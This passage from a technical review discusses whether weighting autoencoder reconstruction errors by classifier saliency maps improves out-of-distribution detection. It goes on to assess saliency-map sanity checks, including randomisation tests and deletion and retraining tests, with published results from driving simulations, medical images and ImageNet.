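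The gearbox result is perhaps the most discouraging, because weighting the error slightly lowered the AUROC in the 2021 experiment even though the shift was harmful and detection had room to improve. With the 2022 network, moving from low to high load cut fault classification accuracy from 99.1% to 60.5%. The unweighted reconstruction error had an AUROC of only 0.581 on that shift, while the distance between an input's code and the centre of its predicted class reached 0.698, so the codes contained information about the shift that the error missed.

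All these networks were small, and in 2021 Cai and colleagues conceded that other methods detected unknown classes better. A stronger autoencoder might make the weights more useful, but these results don't show that.

### Later alarms in the braking tests

The later detectors from the same group use maps other than the plain gradient, so their results are more relevant to weighting in general than to gradient saliency. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detector on simulated drives in which a car must brake for a stationary car. The training images had rain of at most 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain gradually increased in each of 200 test drives and passed 20 in 92 of them. The delay is the number of frames from when the rain passes 20 to the alarm.

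They also used real recordings from a Ford research vehicle, training on a cloudy drive along freeways and bridges and testing on a sunny drive through residential streets. The table shows the total false alarms and average delay across six detector settings. The I-GOS map weights an autoencoder's errors, and the VisualBackProp map masks the input of the SVDD network.

| Test | Detector and map | False alarms without map | False alarms with map | Delay without map, frames | Delay with map, frames |
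|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Autoencoder, I-GOS | 4 in 648 | 3 in 648 | 18.6 | 22.9 |
| Braking | SVDD, VisualBackProp | 4 in 648 | 5 in 648 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Ford | Autoencoder, I-GOS | 0 in 300 | 0 in 300 | 11.9 | 14.5 |
| Ford | SVDD, VisualBackProp | 0 in 300 | 0 in 300 | 11.5 | 12.0 |

False alarms were rare with or without a map, so the maps could do little to reduce them. The alarm came later with the map in all 36 paired settings that Cai and Koutsoukos report, including a further set of runs with different thresholds. For the braking autoencoder the difference is 4.3 frames, or 0.21 seconds, during which a car at the simulated starting speeds travels five or six metres. Cai and Koutsoukos write that all four detectors respond within 20 frames, but with I-GOS the braking delays range from 21 to 24.

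The extra delay could have come from a shared threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the settings for the plain detectors and reused them with the maps, but weights can change how fast evidence accumulates. In the further runs, they tuned each detector separately to give no false alarms. The I-GOS version was still 4.7 frames slower on average and missed three of 276 OOD drives, while the plain version missed two. A difference of one missed drive means little. One of the original I-GOS settings had no misses or false alarms, so it did better than the tuned setting with the same number of reconstructions.

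Cai and Koutsoukos defend the later alarms by arguing that the network still estimates the distance well when the rain has only just passed 20, so the detector should wait until the rain impairs those estimates. They illustrate this with one drive, in which the weighted p-values stayed higher when the rain first slightly exceeded 20. In the drive with the speed-limit sign, the weights reduced the disturbance that the sign caused, as they had hoped.

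The argument is reasonable, but the average delays can't confirm it, because weights that merely made the detector less sensitive would also delay the alarm. Measuring the delay from when the distance error first becomes dangerous would help distinguish the two explanations. The controller aims to stop between one and three metres from the other car, so an error of one metre might be a suitable starting point. The argument fits the Ford recordings less well, because their unfamiliar conditions don't develop gradually from familiar ones. It also doesn't apply to the 2021 results on unknown classes, where every label the classifier gives to an OOD image is wrong.

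### Fewer misses with relevance weights

The best result for weighting comes from the 2022 detector of Cai and colleagues, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation in a similar braking simulation. They tested three kinds of change, with 50 OOD drives each:

- rain between 30 and 100, after training on at most 20;
- distances between 15 and 45 metres, which they had removed from the training data;
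- a lead vehicle of twice the normal size.

| Change | Misses, plain | Misses, weighted | False alarms, plain | False alarms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 3 |
| Missing distances | 13 and 11 | 3 and 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Oversized vehicle | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 3 |

Each pair of numbers gives the results out of 50 drives, first with five reconstructions and then with ten. The fall from 13 misses to 3 is hard to attribute to chance, since an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. Cai and colleagues take this fall as confirmation that the relevance weights make detection more robust.

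But a detector that raises alarms more readily will also miss less. In the other two tests, the weighted detector gave false alarms on up to 8% of familiar drives and the plain one on none. Cai and colleagues also found that the weights made the alarm come earlier for the oversized vehicle, the opposite of what happened with I-GOS. One would expect all of this if the relevance weights had simply lowered the effective threshold. The rise in false alarms is uncertain, though, because the difference between four false alarms in 50 drives and none in 50 has a p-value of 0.12.

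We have no false-alarm rate for the missing distances, because a car braking from 50 metres passes through the gap in the training data, so no complete drive of this kind is familiar. Two more measurements would help show whether the weights improve detection. The first is to lower the plain detector's threshold until it also gives false alarms on 8% of familiar drives, then count its misses. The second is to test both detectors on short stretches of road at distances below 15 metres, which the retrained network's training data did include.

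### Road images and their saliency maps

In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared three autoencoders trained on street images from California. One learned to copy the photographs using squared error, as in earlier work. The other two learned to copy VisualBackProp maps, one using squared error and the other using structural similarity (SSIM). The unfamiliar images came from a model car on an indoor track.

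The maps improved the separation between the two sources, and SSIM improved it further. With both, similarity averaged about 0.7 for 500 familiar images and almost 0 for 500 indoor ones, and the detector flagged every indoor image. Chen and colleagues conclude that the maps are necessary for filtering out irrelevant detail. But they did not try SSIM on the photographs themselves, so we don't know how much the maps contributed to the best result.

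Their other experiment suggests that the benefit of saliency may sometimes be small. When they added noise to the street images, squared error failed to separate the noisy images from the clean ones, with similar results for saliency maps and photographs. Only the version that used SSIM separated them.

Chen and colleagues also did not compare the maps with a simple substitute such as an edge detector. Street scenes and an indoor track differ so much that edge maps alone might separate them just as well. To show that the saliency maps reflect training, they had trained a network on random steering angles, and its map did not pick out the road's edges. Building a detector from that network's maps would have been a stronger control.

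In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues ran ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. They replaced the saliency map with the raw photograph, left out the attacked training images, or trained the two networks one after the other instead of together. The complete system was best at separating clean images from attacked ones. But its detector had been trained on attacks of the same type, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar scenes. They report that most of the variants did equally well on images from other driving datasets.

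In the same paper, a variational autoencoder trained on one set of road images flagged every image from the indoor track. When Chen and colleagues gave it VisualBackProp maps instead of the photographs, it flagged only 5%. Filtering can evidently remove the difference that a detector needs.

They also found that brightening the photographs increased the steering error but hardly changed the reconstruction errors of ordinary autoencoders. The complete system's score rose along with the steering error. SSIM's tolerance of lighting changes is therefore less of an advantage here, because those changes made the steering network less accurate.

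### What could explain a null result

Weights can only redistribute an autoencoder's errors, so they can't help when it reconstructs an unfamiliar input well. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives the extreme example of an entirely black image coded as zeros. An autoencoder without constant terms outputs zeros for it, so the error is zero whatever the weights. More generally, Zhou shows that an upper limit on the squared error grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input's values, so faint or plain inputs tend to have small errors. Chen and colleagues (2020) found that an autoencoder trained on street images reconstructed plainer indoor images better than its own training images.

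Zhou's remedy has the autoencoder reconstruct the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the pixels, and its score divides out the size of the values. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar data, a threshold that accepted 95% of them accepted only 0.2% of the images from one OOD set. The comparison with pixel weighting is indirect, but it suggests that knowledge of the task can help more when it determines what the autoencoder reconstructs than when it weights the pixels.

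Even large reconstruction errors may appear at the wrong pixels. Feeney and Hughes (2021), in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization*, trained an autoencoder on the digits 0 to 4 and tested it on all ten digits. For each image, they compared the error at every pixel with the input gradient of the total error, which is the autoencoder's loss rather than a classifier's output.

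If the reconstruction stayed fixed, the two maps would rank the pixels identically. It doesn't, because every input pixel affects the code and so can affect the whole copy. With $n$ pixels and mean squared error $\bar r$,

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{n}\left[(x_i - \hat{x}_i) - \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)\frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is the error at pixel $i$. The sum is the effect that pixel $i$ has, through the code, on errors at all pixels. Feeney and Hughes found that this indirect effect matters a good deal. The gradient map and the error map most often shared four of their ten highest pixels for familiar digits and two for new ones. They shared more than half in 19% of familiar images and 8% of new ones. In images 28 pixels wide, at least one of the gradient map's top ten pixels was typically eight or nine pixels from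 the nearest top-ten pixel in the error map.

The overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of ten pixels out of 784 would share 0.13 pixels on average. Feeney and Hughes also had no labels showing which pixels of a 7 are "new" to a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4. They treat the gradient as the reference and conclude that pixel errors are not sufficient to locate novelty. It is safer to conclude that the pixel with a large error often isn't the one that caused it.

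Weighting has a problem when an unfamiliar stroke causes errors elsewhere in the copy, because the formula multiplies the classifier's weight at each pixel by the error at the same pixel. Suppose the stroke lies where the classifier is most sensitive, but it distorts the code so that the copy is wrong at the other end of the digit. The small error at the stroke then gets a large weight, and the large error at the other end gets a small one.

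Weighting also makes the score noisier, because the score then depends on fewer pixels. If the squared errors at 400 pixels vary independently, and each is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation for OOD inputs, their sum gives an AUROC of about 0.92, assuming it is roughly normal. If the weights concentrate the score on 100 of these pixels, the AUROC falls to 0.76. Those 100 pixels would need twice the average shift to bring it back to 0.92. In practice, errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated, which reduces the loss, but squaring the weights concentrates the score further.

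### The invisible gorilla effect

A map of the regions a classifier uses does not show whether unfamiliar things tend to resemble those regions. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on small artefacts such as ink marks and found that most did better when the artefact's colour resembled that of the region the classifier relies on. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

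One of the classifiers separates malignant from benign skin lesions. The Mahalanobis score, a widely used detector based on distances between internal features, had an AUROC of 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for green, purple and black ink. Red ink is closer in colour to the reddish-brown lesions, so this result goes against the usual assumption that OOD inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data.

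The red-ink figure comes from only 22 images, and averaging it over 25 trained models, as Anthony and colleagues did, doesn't make up for that. About 2,100 of their images show a colour chart beside the lesion, and the gap there is much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.967 for similar colours and 0.954 for dissimilar ones. They then recoloured the charts to rule out other differences between the photographs. Turning the reddish and yellow charts black lowered their AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the others the average colour of a lesion raised theirs from 0.954 to 0.961. So the effect is real for this detector, but its size depends heavily on the artefact.

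An experiment with chest X-rays comes closer to showing that the region itself matters. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares at random positions as artefacts. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares about 6% better than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the heart in every training image and trained new classifiers, the score detected dark squares about 4% better than bright ones.

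The drop for dissimilar colours averaged 7.1 percentage points among detectors that use internal features and 1.5 points among those that use the classifier's output or last hidden layer. Anthony and colleagues attribute much of this drop to directions in which the features of familiar images already vary a lot. Colour differences tend to lie along these directions, and methods like the Mahalanobis score give such differences less weight. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the drop for several detectors. Random colour changes during training had mixed effects, and the strongest ones reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

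None of the 40 detectors weights a reconstruction error by a gradient map, so the implications for weighting are conjecture. The one exception to the pattern was a plain reconstruction error from a diffusion model, which reconstructs images by removing noise. This detector showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. That makes sense, because the diffusion model is not connected to the classifier and nothing should bias it towards the classifier's region. Multiplying the error by the classifier's gradient map would connect the two. If the classifier responds strongly to reddish pixels wherever they are, the weights could introduce the colour bias into a detector that did not have it.

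The experiments concern only the colour of an artefact, but its position is an even more obvious risk for a weighted error. Ink beside a lesion may get little weight whatever its colour. That would be fine if the classifier also ignored the ink, but its accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

### A fair test of gradient weights

A good experiment would compare the trained classifier's gradient with other sets of weights, using the same autoencoder and the same reconstructions throughout.

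| Other weights | What it would mean if they did as well as the trained gradient |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | The map adds nothing |
| Gradient of an untrained copy of the classifier | The network's architecture and the image are enough, and training doesn't matter |
| Trained gradient, shuffled across the pixels of each image | The size and concentration of the weights matter, but not their position |
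| Output of an edge detector | No classifier is needed |

The shuffled map matters most for the softmax gradient. Shuffling keeps the factor $S_y(1 - S_y)$, so an unnormalised score still depends on the classifier's confidence. If the shuffled weights beat equal weights, confidence is a likely source of the gain, and the engineer could get it more simply from the softmax baseline. Running every comparison with and without normalisation would show whether confidence is the source. Shuffling also breaks up the smooth patches of a natural map, so a useful extra comparison would give each image the map of another image from the same predicted class.

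Each set of weights needs its own calibration. The comparison should then report both AUROC and the share of OOD inputs caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. Reporting both would have resolved the doubt about the relevance weights. Tuning should use OOD examples that are left out of the final test, because tuning choices can strongly affect the result. Anthony and colleagues show that choosing a different layer for the Mahalanobis score could make red ink no easier to detect than black.

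The experimenter should repeat the whole experiment with new random seeds and, when testing on unknown classes, with new choices of the classes left out. Two sets of weights should be compared by their difference within each run. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, five runs give a 95% interval of about ±0.012, which is too wide to detect an average loss as small as the 0.008 in the 2021 results. Twenty runs narrow it to ±0.005.

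Finally, the test has to separate shifts that damage the prediction from shifts that don't. Suppose a plain detector flags 80% of harmful shifts and 60% of harmless ones, and a weighted detector flags 80% and 20%. If the two kinds are equally common, the plain detector catches 70% of all OOD inputs and the weighted one 50%. A pooled measure therefore favours the plain detector, although an engineer who only wants warnings of bad predictions would choose the weighted one. Cai and Koutsoukos had data that could separate the two kinds of shift. They simulated 105 drives with lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car, and the car crashed in 69. Their detectors raised an alarm in all 105, but Cai and Koutsoukos don't report whether the saliency maps made the alarms weaker or later in the 36 drives without a crash.

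It is safer to sort inputs by type of shift, using the average loss of accuracy on many images, than by whether each prediction was correct. A classifier can be right by luck on an image too damaged to support any diagnosis, and Anthony and colleagues count such images as ones a detector should flag. For the skin classifier, an experimenter could place the same ink mark on the lesion or beside it, in a similar or a dissimilar colour, and measure the loss of accuracy and the detection rate for each combination. With good weights, the detection rate would rise and fall with the loss of accuracy.

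## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

A gradient map from an untrained network is a useful control for a detector, and it is also the basis of a widely used test of saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They tested this with random weights and, separately, with shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, but some maps that look much more convincing did not.

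### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the random-weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomise the layers cumulatively, from the top layer, which computes the logits, down towards the input. After randomising each layer, they recompute the map and compare it with the original. They also randomise each layer on its own while keeping the others trained.

The shuffled-label test trains a new network with the same architecture on randomly permuted labels, so one picture of a 3 may be labelled 8 and another 1. The network can only memorise the images. It exceeded 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on test images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot show how that network connects images with their correct labels.

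The random-weight test covered Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The shuffled-label test covered only the small networks. They used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation between the pixels' values, including their signs;
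- the same correlation between absolute values;
- SSIM, the index that Chen and colleagues used in their detector;
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

To see what unrelated maps would score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs to Gaussian noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

| Map | How it differs from the plain gradient | Result |
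|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | Changes in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | Combines gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer | Changes in both tests |
| Guided Backpropagation | Drops negative derivatives at every ReLU on the way back | Random weights leave it almost unchanged; with shuffled labels it still highlights the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | Random weights leave it almost unchanged |
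| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient by the pixel values | Signs change, but the outline of the image remains |

The failure of Guided Backpropagation could matter in practice. Adebayo and colleagues also applied it to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Its maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used them to check what the network had learned.

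When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of Inception v3, the signed rank correlation for gradient × input fell to about zero almost at once, but the absolute values stayed correlated and a bird's outline stayed visible. This is a problem for detectors that square the weights, because squaring removes the signs and keeps only the sizes, which changed much less. The plain gradient avoids this because it isn't multiplied by the input.

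Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) may have the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues note that one common form of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks without bias terms. The relevance weights that reduced misses in the 2022 braking tests may therefore have partly followed the brightness of the camera image. Weighting the errors by the squared pixel values, without a classifier, would test this with little computation.

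Adebayo and colleagues tested gradients of the logit, whereas the 2021 detector uses gradients of the softmax score. The softmax gradient depends on differences between the logit gradients, so it should change when they do, but the published test doesn't show this.

### Why a map can look right without training

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image and needs neither a classifier nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on three photographs, and the results looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An edge map of a bird highlights the bird's outline, so a viewer who knows that the classifier labeled the photograph "bird" can easily mistake the map for an explanation of that label.

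Part of the resemblance comes from the structure of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small one that applies a single 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on the filter and which nearby units are active. In a uniform region, the units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some units switch on or off and the derivative changes.

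A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the first four pixels have a value of 0.2 and the next four have a value of 0.8. The filter triples each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. Away from the ends of the row, the only negative output is at the last dark pixel, where it is $0.6 - 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.4$, so the ReLU unit there is off. The derivative is 1 in the flat regions, but 2, −2 and 2 at the three pixels around the edge. Squaring these values gives weights of 1 in the flat regions and 4 around the edge, even though the filter is untrained.

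Weights that emphasize image edges could harm a detector. Chen and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained with squared error blurred even familiar road photographs. Blurring causes errors at edges, so these weights would magnify errors that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, passes the random-weight test, but its map from a network with random weights looks like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. Using a saliency map from an untrained network is therefore a different control from giving each pixel a random weight, because the map can still follow the image.

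### What passing proves

A map that passes both tests depends on the network's weights and on the training labels, but it may still rank the features wrongly. In the earlier two-class example, the logit difference was $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, so the correct sensitivities are 2, 0.5 and 0. A faulty program that swapped the first two would still pass, because its map would also change after randomisation.

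A map can also pass this test without containing any information about the image or the prediction. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and draw the map from its output. Changing any weight would then change the whole map.

A map can pass the randomisation test partly because of how it is built. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient × input for every label. They keep a pixel only if the chosen label gives it a higher positive score, or a lower negative one, than any other label. In a randomised network with $k$ labels, each label is about equally likely to meet this condition at a given pixel, so only about one pixel in $k$ remains. When they randomised any layer of an ImageNet classifier, the map became almost blank. The method is a sensible way to remove features that all labels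 share, but the blank map would appear whether or not the trained network's map had ranked the pixels correctly.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition. A map that doesn't depend on the trained weights can't explain what the network learned in training. But a map can stay similar after randomisation even when the method does depend on the weights.

### Tasks that hide the difference

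An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained classifier should use the digit, so its saliency map should highlight it. The map from an untrained convolutional network may highlight the digit too, because the network responds to strokes. The two maps could then be similar even if both were correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images appear in the test.

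They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on other parts of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from half-erased ones. Guided Backpropagation then gave visibly different maps for the trained and untrained networks, even on whole digits.

Another experiment added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to recognise. Yona and Greenfeld also joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, maps from the trained network concentrated on the relevant photograph, while those from a random network covered both. Plain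 gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed.

The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reaches the same conclusion. If a method fails the test, this shows that the network's architecture can produce plausible maps for some combinations of method and task, but it doesn't show that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

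The objection matters less when an engineer is choosing weights for one detector. If trained and untrained networks give the same weights on that detector's images, training the classifier hasn't improved the weights, whatever the reason. The engineer can't conclude that the method would also fail on road scenes, but doesn't need to know that to choose weights for this detector.

### Noise and leftover structure

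Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to the measures of similarity as well as to the order in which the test randomises layers. Their first point is that noisy maps get the best scores. SSIM multiplies two factors, and for patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps one of them is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

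Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, so with variances of 0.05 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, the factor is only 0.009. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps whose expected covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected absolute SSIM. They proved similar results for rank correlation and squared distance. The near-zero scores in the noise comparison by Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the same problem.

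In deep ReLU networks, the gradient can vary so sharply between nearby inputs that it resembles noise. Its map would then differ after randomisation partly because it hardly resembles any other map, even one from the same network, and this weakens the evidence in favour of plain gradients. One baseline is to add faint noise to an image and compare the trained network's maps before and after. If those maps are already dissimilar, low similarity after randomisation is weak evidence that the map depends on training. Another baseline is to compare the network's map with one from a second network trained with a different random seed, although two good networks may rely on somewhat different pixels.

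The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should still mark it as irrelevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the layers above are randomised. Binder and colleagues compare two groups, each with the same number of activations, feeding a neuron with random weights. If every activation in one group is at least ten times any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding a positive contribution from the stronger one.

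Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a saliency map that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the network.

But this second objection applies mainly to the early steps of the test. At the last step no trained layer is left, and Guided Backpropagation still produced nearly the same X-ray maps. Skip connections can still preserve part of the calculation at that step, but nothing the network learned remains for them to carry.

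Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but recommend using it only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank maps. They also found that Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient at finding regions whose blurring lowered the classifier's score, so one map can do better than another on this test and worse on the random-weight test. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which also does poorly in the random-weight test, but their mathematical argument doesn't depend on that.

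### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) changes the order of randomisation and proposes two new scores. Randomising a single layer reduced the accuracy of two ImageNet networks to chance, whether randomisation started at the top or the bottom. But the maps, including those from Guided Backpropagation, changed more when it started at the bottom. This supports the view that randomising only the top layers can make a map look less sensitive than it is.

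One of the new scores reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps with SSIM. With this score, the similarity between gradient maps before and after randomisation rose sharply, while the similarity for Guided Backpropagation barely changed. This suggests that noise had helped the gradient's earlier score by lowering the similarity, as Binder and colleagues suspected. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for the other, so noise doesn't seem to explain most of the differences.

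The other score drops the comparison between maps and measures how complex each one is. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's pixel values into 100 bins and compute the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network, on the assumption that a faithful map should become less orderly. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 result, but no method did best across all their datasets and networks.

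This score has a serious weakness for a detector. Entropy depends on how many pixels have each value but not on where they are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves the entropy unchanged, although it would change which reconstruction errors the detector counts.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test averaged 0.61 over 16 comparisons. The noise-reduced score was slightly higher at 0.62, as was the entropy score at 0.65. The maps from every saliency method they tried changed to some extent after randomisation, so they count all the methods as passing the yes-or-no version of the test.

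Results for one network may not carry over to another either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of map on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored how the maps changed on 15 images and found that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of map. All four maps scored 7 with one network and 5 with another. With the third, two scored 5 and two scored 1. The two low-scoring maps had a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, and this pattern also raised their SSIM. The sample is small and the scoring subjective, but the result is a good reason for engineers to test the classifier they use.

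### Running the test on a detector

Chen and colleagues ran an informal version of the shuffled-label test when they made a comparison with a network trained on random steering angles. They relied on an example image and did not measure how similar the maps were. They also used VisualBackProp to produce the maps, so the result is not direct evidence about gradients.

For the 2021 detector of Cai and colleagues, a full version could work as follows:

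1. Keep the trained network for the reconstructions and predicted classes. Randomise a separate copy, including its biases and any normalisation settings, and use it only to compute the weights.
2. Differentiate the output for the same class in both networks, namely the class that the trained network predicts.
3. Normalise both sets of weights so that their squares add up to 1.
4. Record the rank correlation between the squared weights, and the AUROC with trained, randomised and equal weights.
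5. Repeat with many random initialisations, then with a classifier trained on shuffled labels.

The separate copy is necessary because the same encoder classifies the input and produces the code for the decoder. Randomising the encoder in place would ruin the reconstructions, so the AUROC could change even if the weights had no effect.

An untrained ten-class network usually gives every class a softmax score near 0.1, so the factor $S_y(1 - S_y)$ is about 0.09 for every image. Without normalisation, randomising the classifier would therefore also remove the effect of its confidence, which might raise the AUROC.

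Random initialisations need no training, so the engineer can quickly try 19 of them. Suppose the trained weights give a higher AUROC than all 19. If training made no difference, so that the trained result was exchangeable with the others, this would happen only one time in 20. The shuffled-label network takes longer to prepare but allows a more specific test. It has learned to tell the training images apart, so a drop in AUROC with its weights suggests that correct labels matter, beyond the effects of training in general.

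| Similarity of the weights | AUROC with untrained weights | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | About the same | The image and the architecture largely determine the weights |
| Low | About the same | Training changes the weights, but this doesn't help detection |
| Low | Lower | Training makes the weights more useful for detection |
| High | Lower | Small differences matter, or the similarity measure misses them |
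| Either | Higher | Training makes the weights less useful for these OOD inputs |

Including equal weights in the comparison could also help explain the slight drops in performance in the 2021 experiments. If saliency weights from an untrained classifier caused the same drop, the likely reason would be that any uneven weighting makes the score depend on fewer pixels. If weights from the trained classifier caused a larger drop, they would probably be reducing the influence of the errors that reveal unfamiliar inputs.

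## Testing whether the map finds the features the model uses

A gradient map that changes when researchers randomise the network can still highlight pixels the model does not use. To test for this, they either alter the top-ranked pixels and measure the effect on the classifier, or build data in which only a known part of the image can matter. Plain gradients from ordinary classifiers do rather badly on both kinds of test, though some of the tests are hard to trust.

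### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

A deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a neutral value such as grey, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the softmax score of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

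But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, which makes it an OOD input itself. Its score may fall because the image is strange, not because the evidence for the class has gone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. A new network that they trained on such images reached 63.5%, so the images still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

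A masked image's strangeness can also raise its score, since classifiers are sometimes confident about images that look like nothing at all. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, argue that this biases the deletion test. They multiply each masked image's softmax score by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1, computed with an OOD detector. This reduces unjustified confidence but worsens the opposite error, because an image whose score fell only because it looked strange now scores even lower. The method is also circular here, because checking the map inside one OOD detector would require another detector that already works.

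The choice of replacement value can determine the result of a deletion test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. When they replaced patches with black, the area under the deletion curve was 0.355 for a random order and between 0.346 and 0.358 for all six maps. A three-class network with no information left gives each class a probability of about a third on average, so the curves probably fell to that level almost immediately, whichever patches were replaced first.

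Poolpol and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so they could also leave patches out of the computation. The area was then 0.512 for the random order and 0.336 for the best maps. None of these maps was a plain input gradient, but one result is relevant to how to compute one. When they averaged Grad-CAM over all three classes instead of computing it for one, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order, so the choice of class evidently accounted for much of that map's advantage.

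### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which deals with the strangeness directly:

1. Compute the map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

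The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so such images are familiar to it. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack.

They applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (47,386 training photographs of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 training photographs of dishes), and trained five networks for each combination of map and share of pixels removed. The table gives the average accuracy (%) after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better map.

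| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Squared gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

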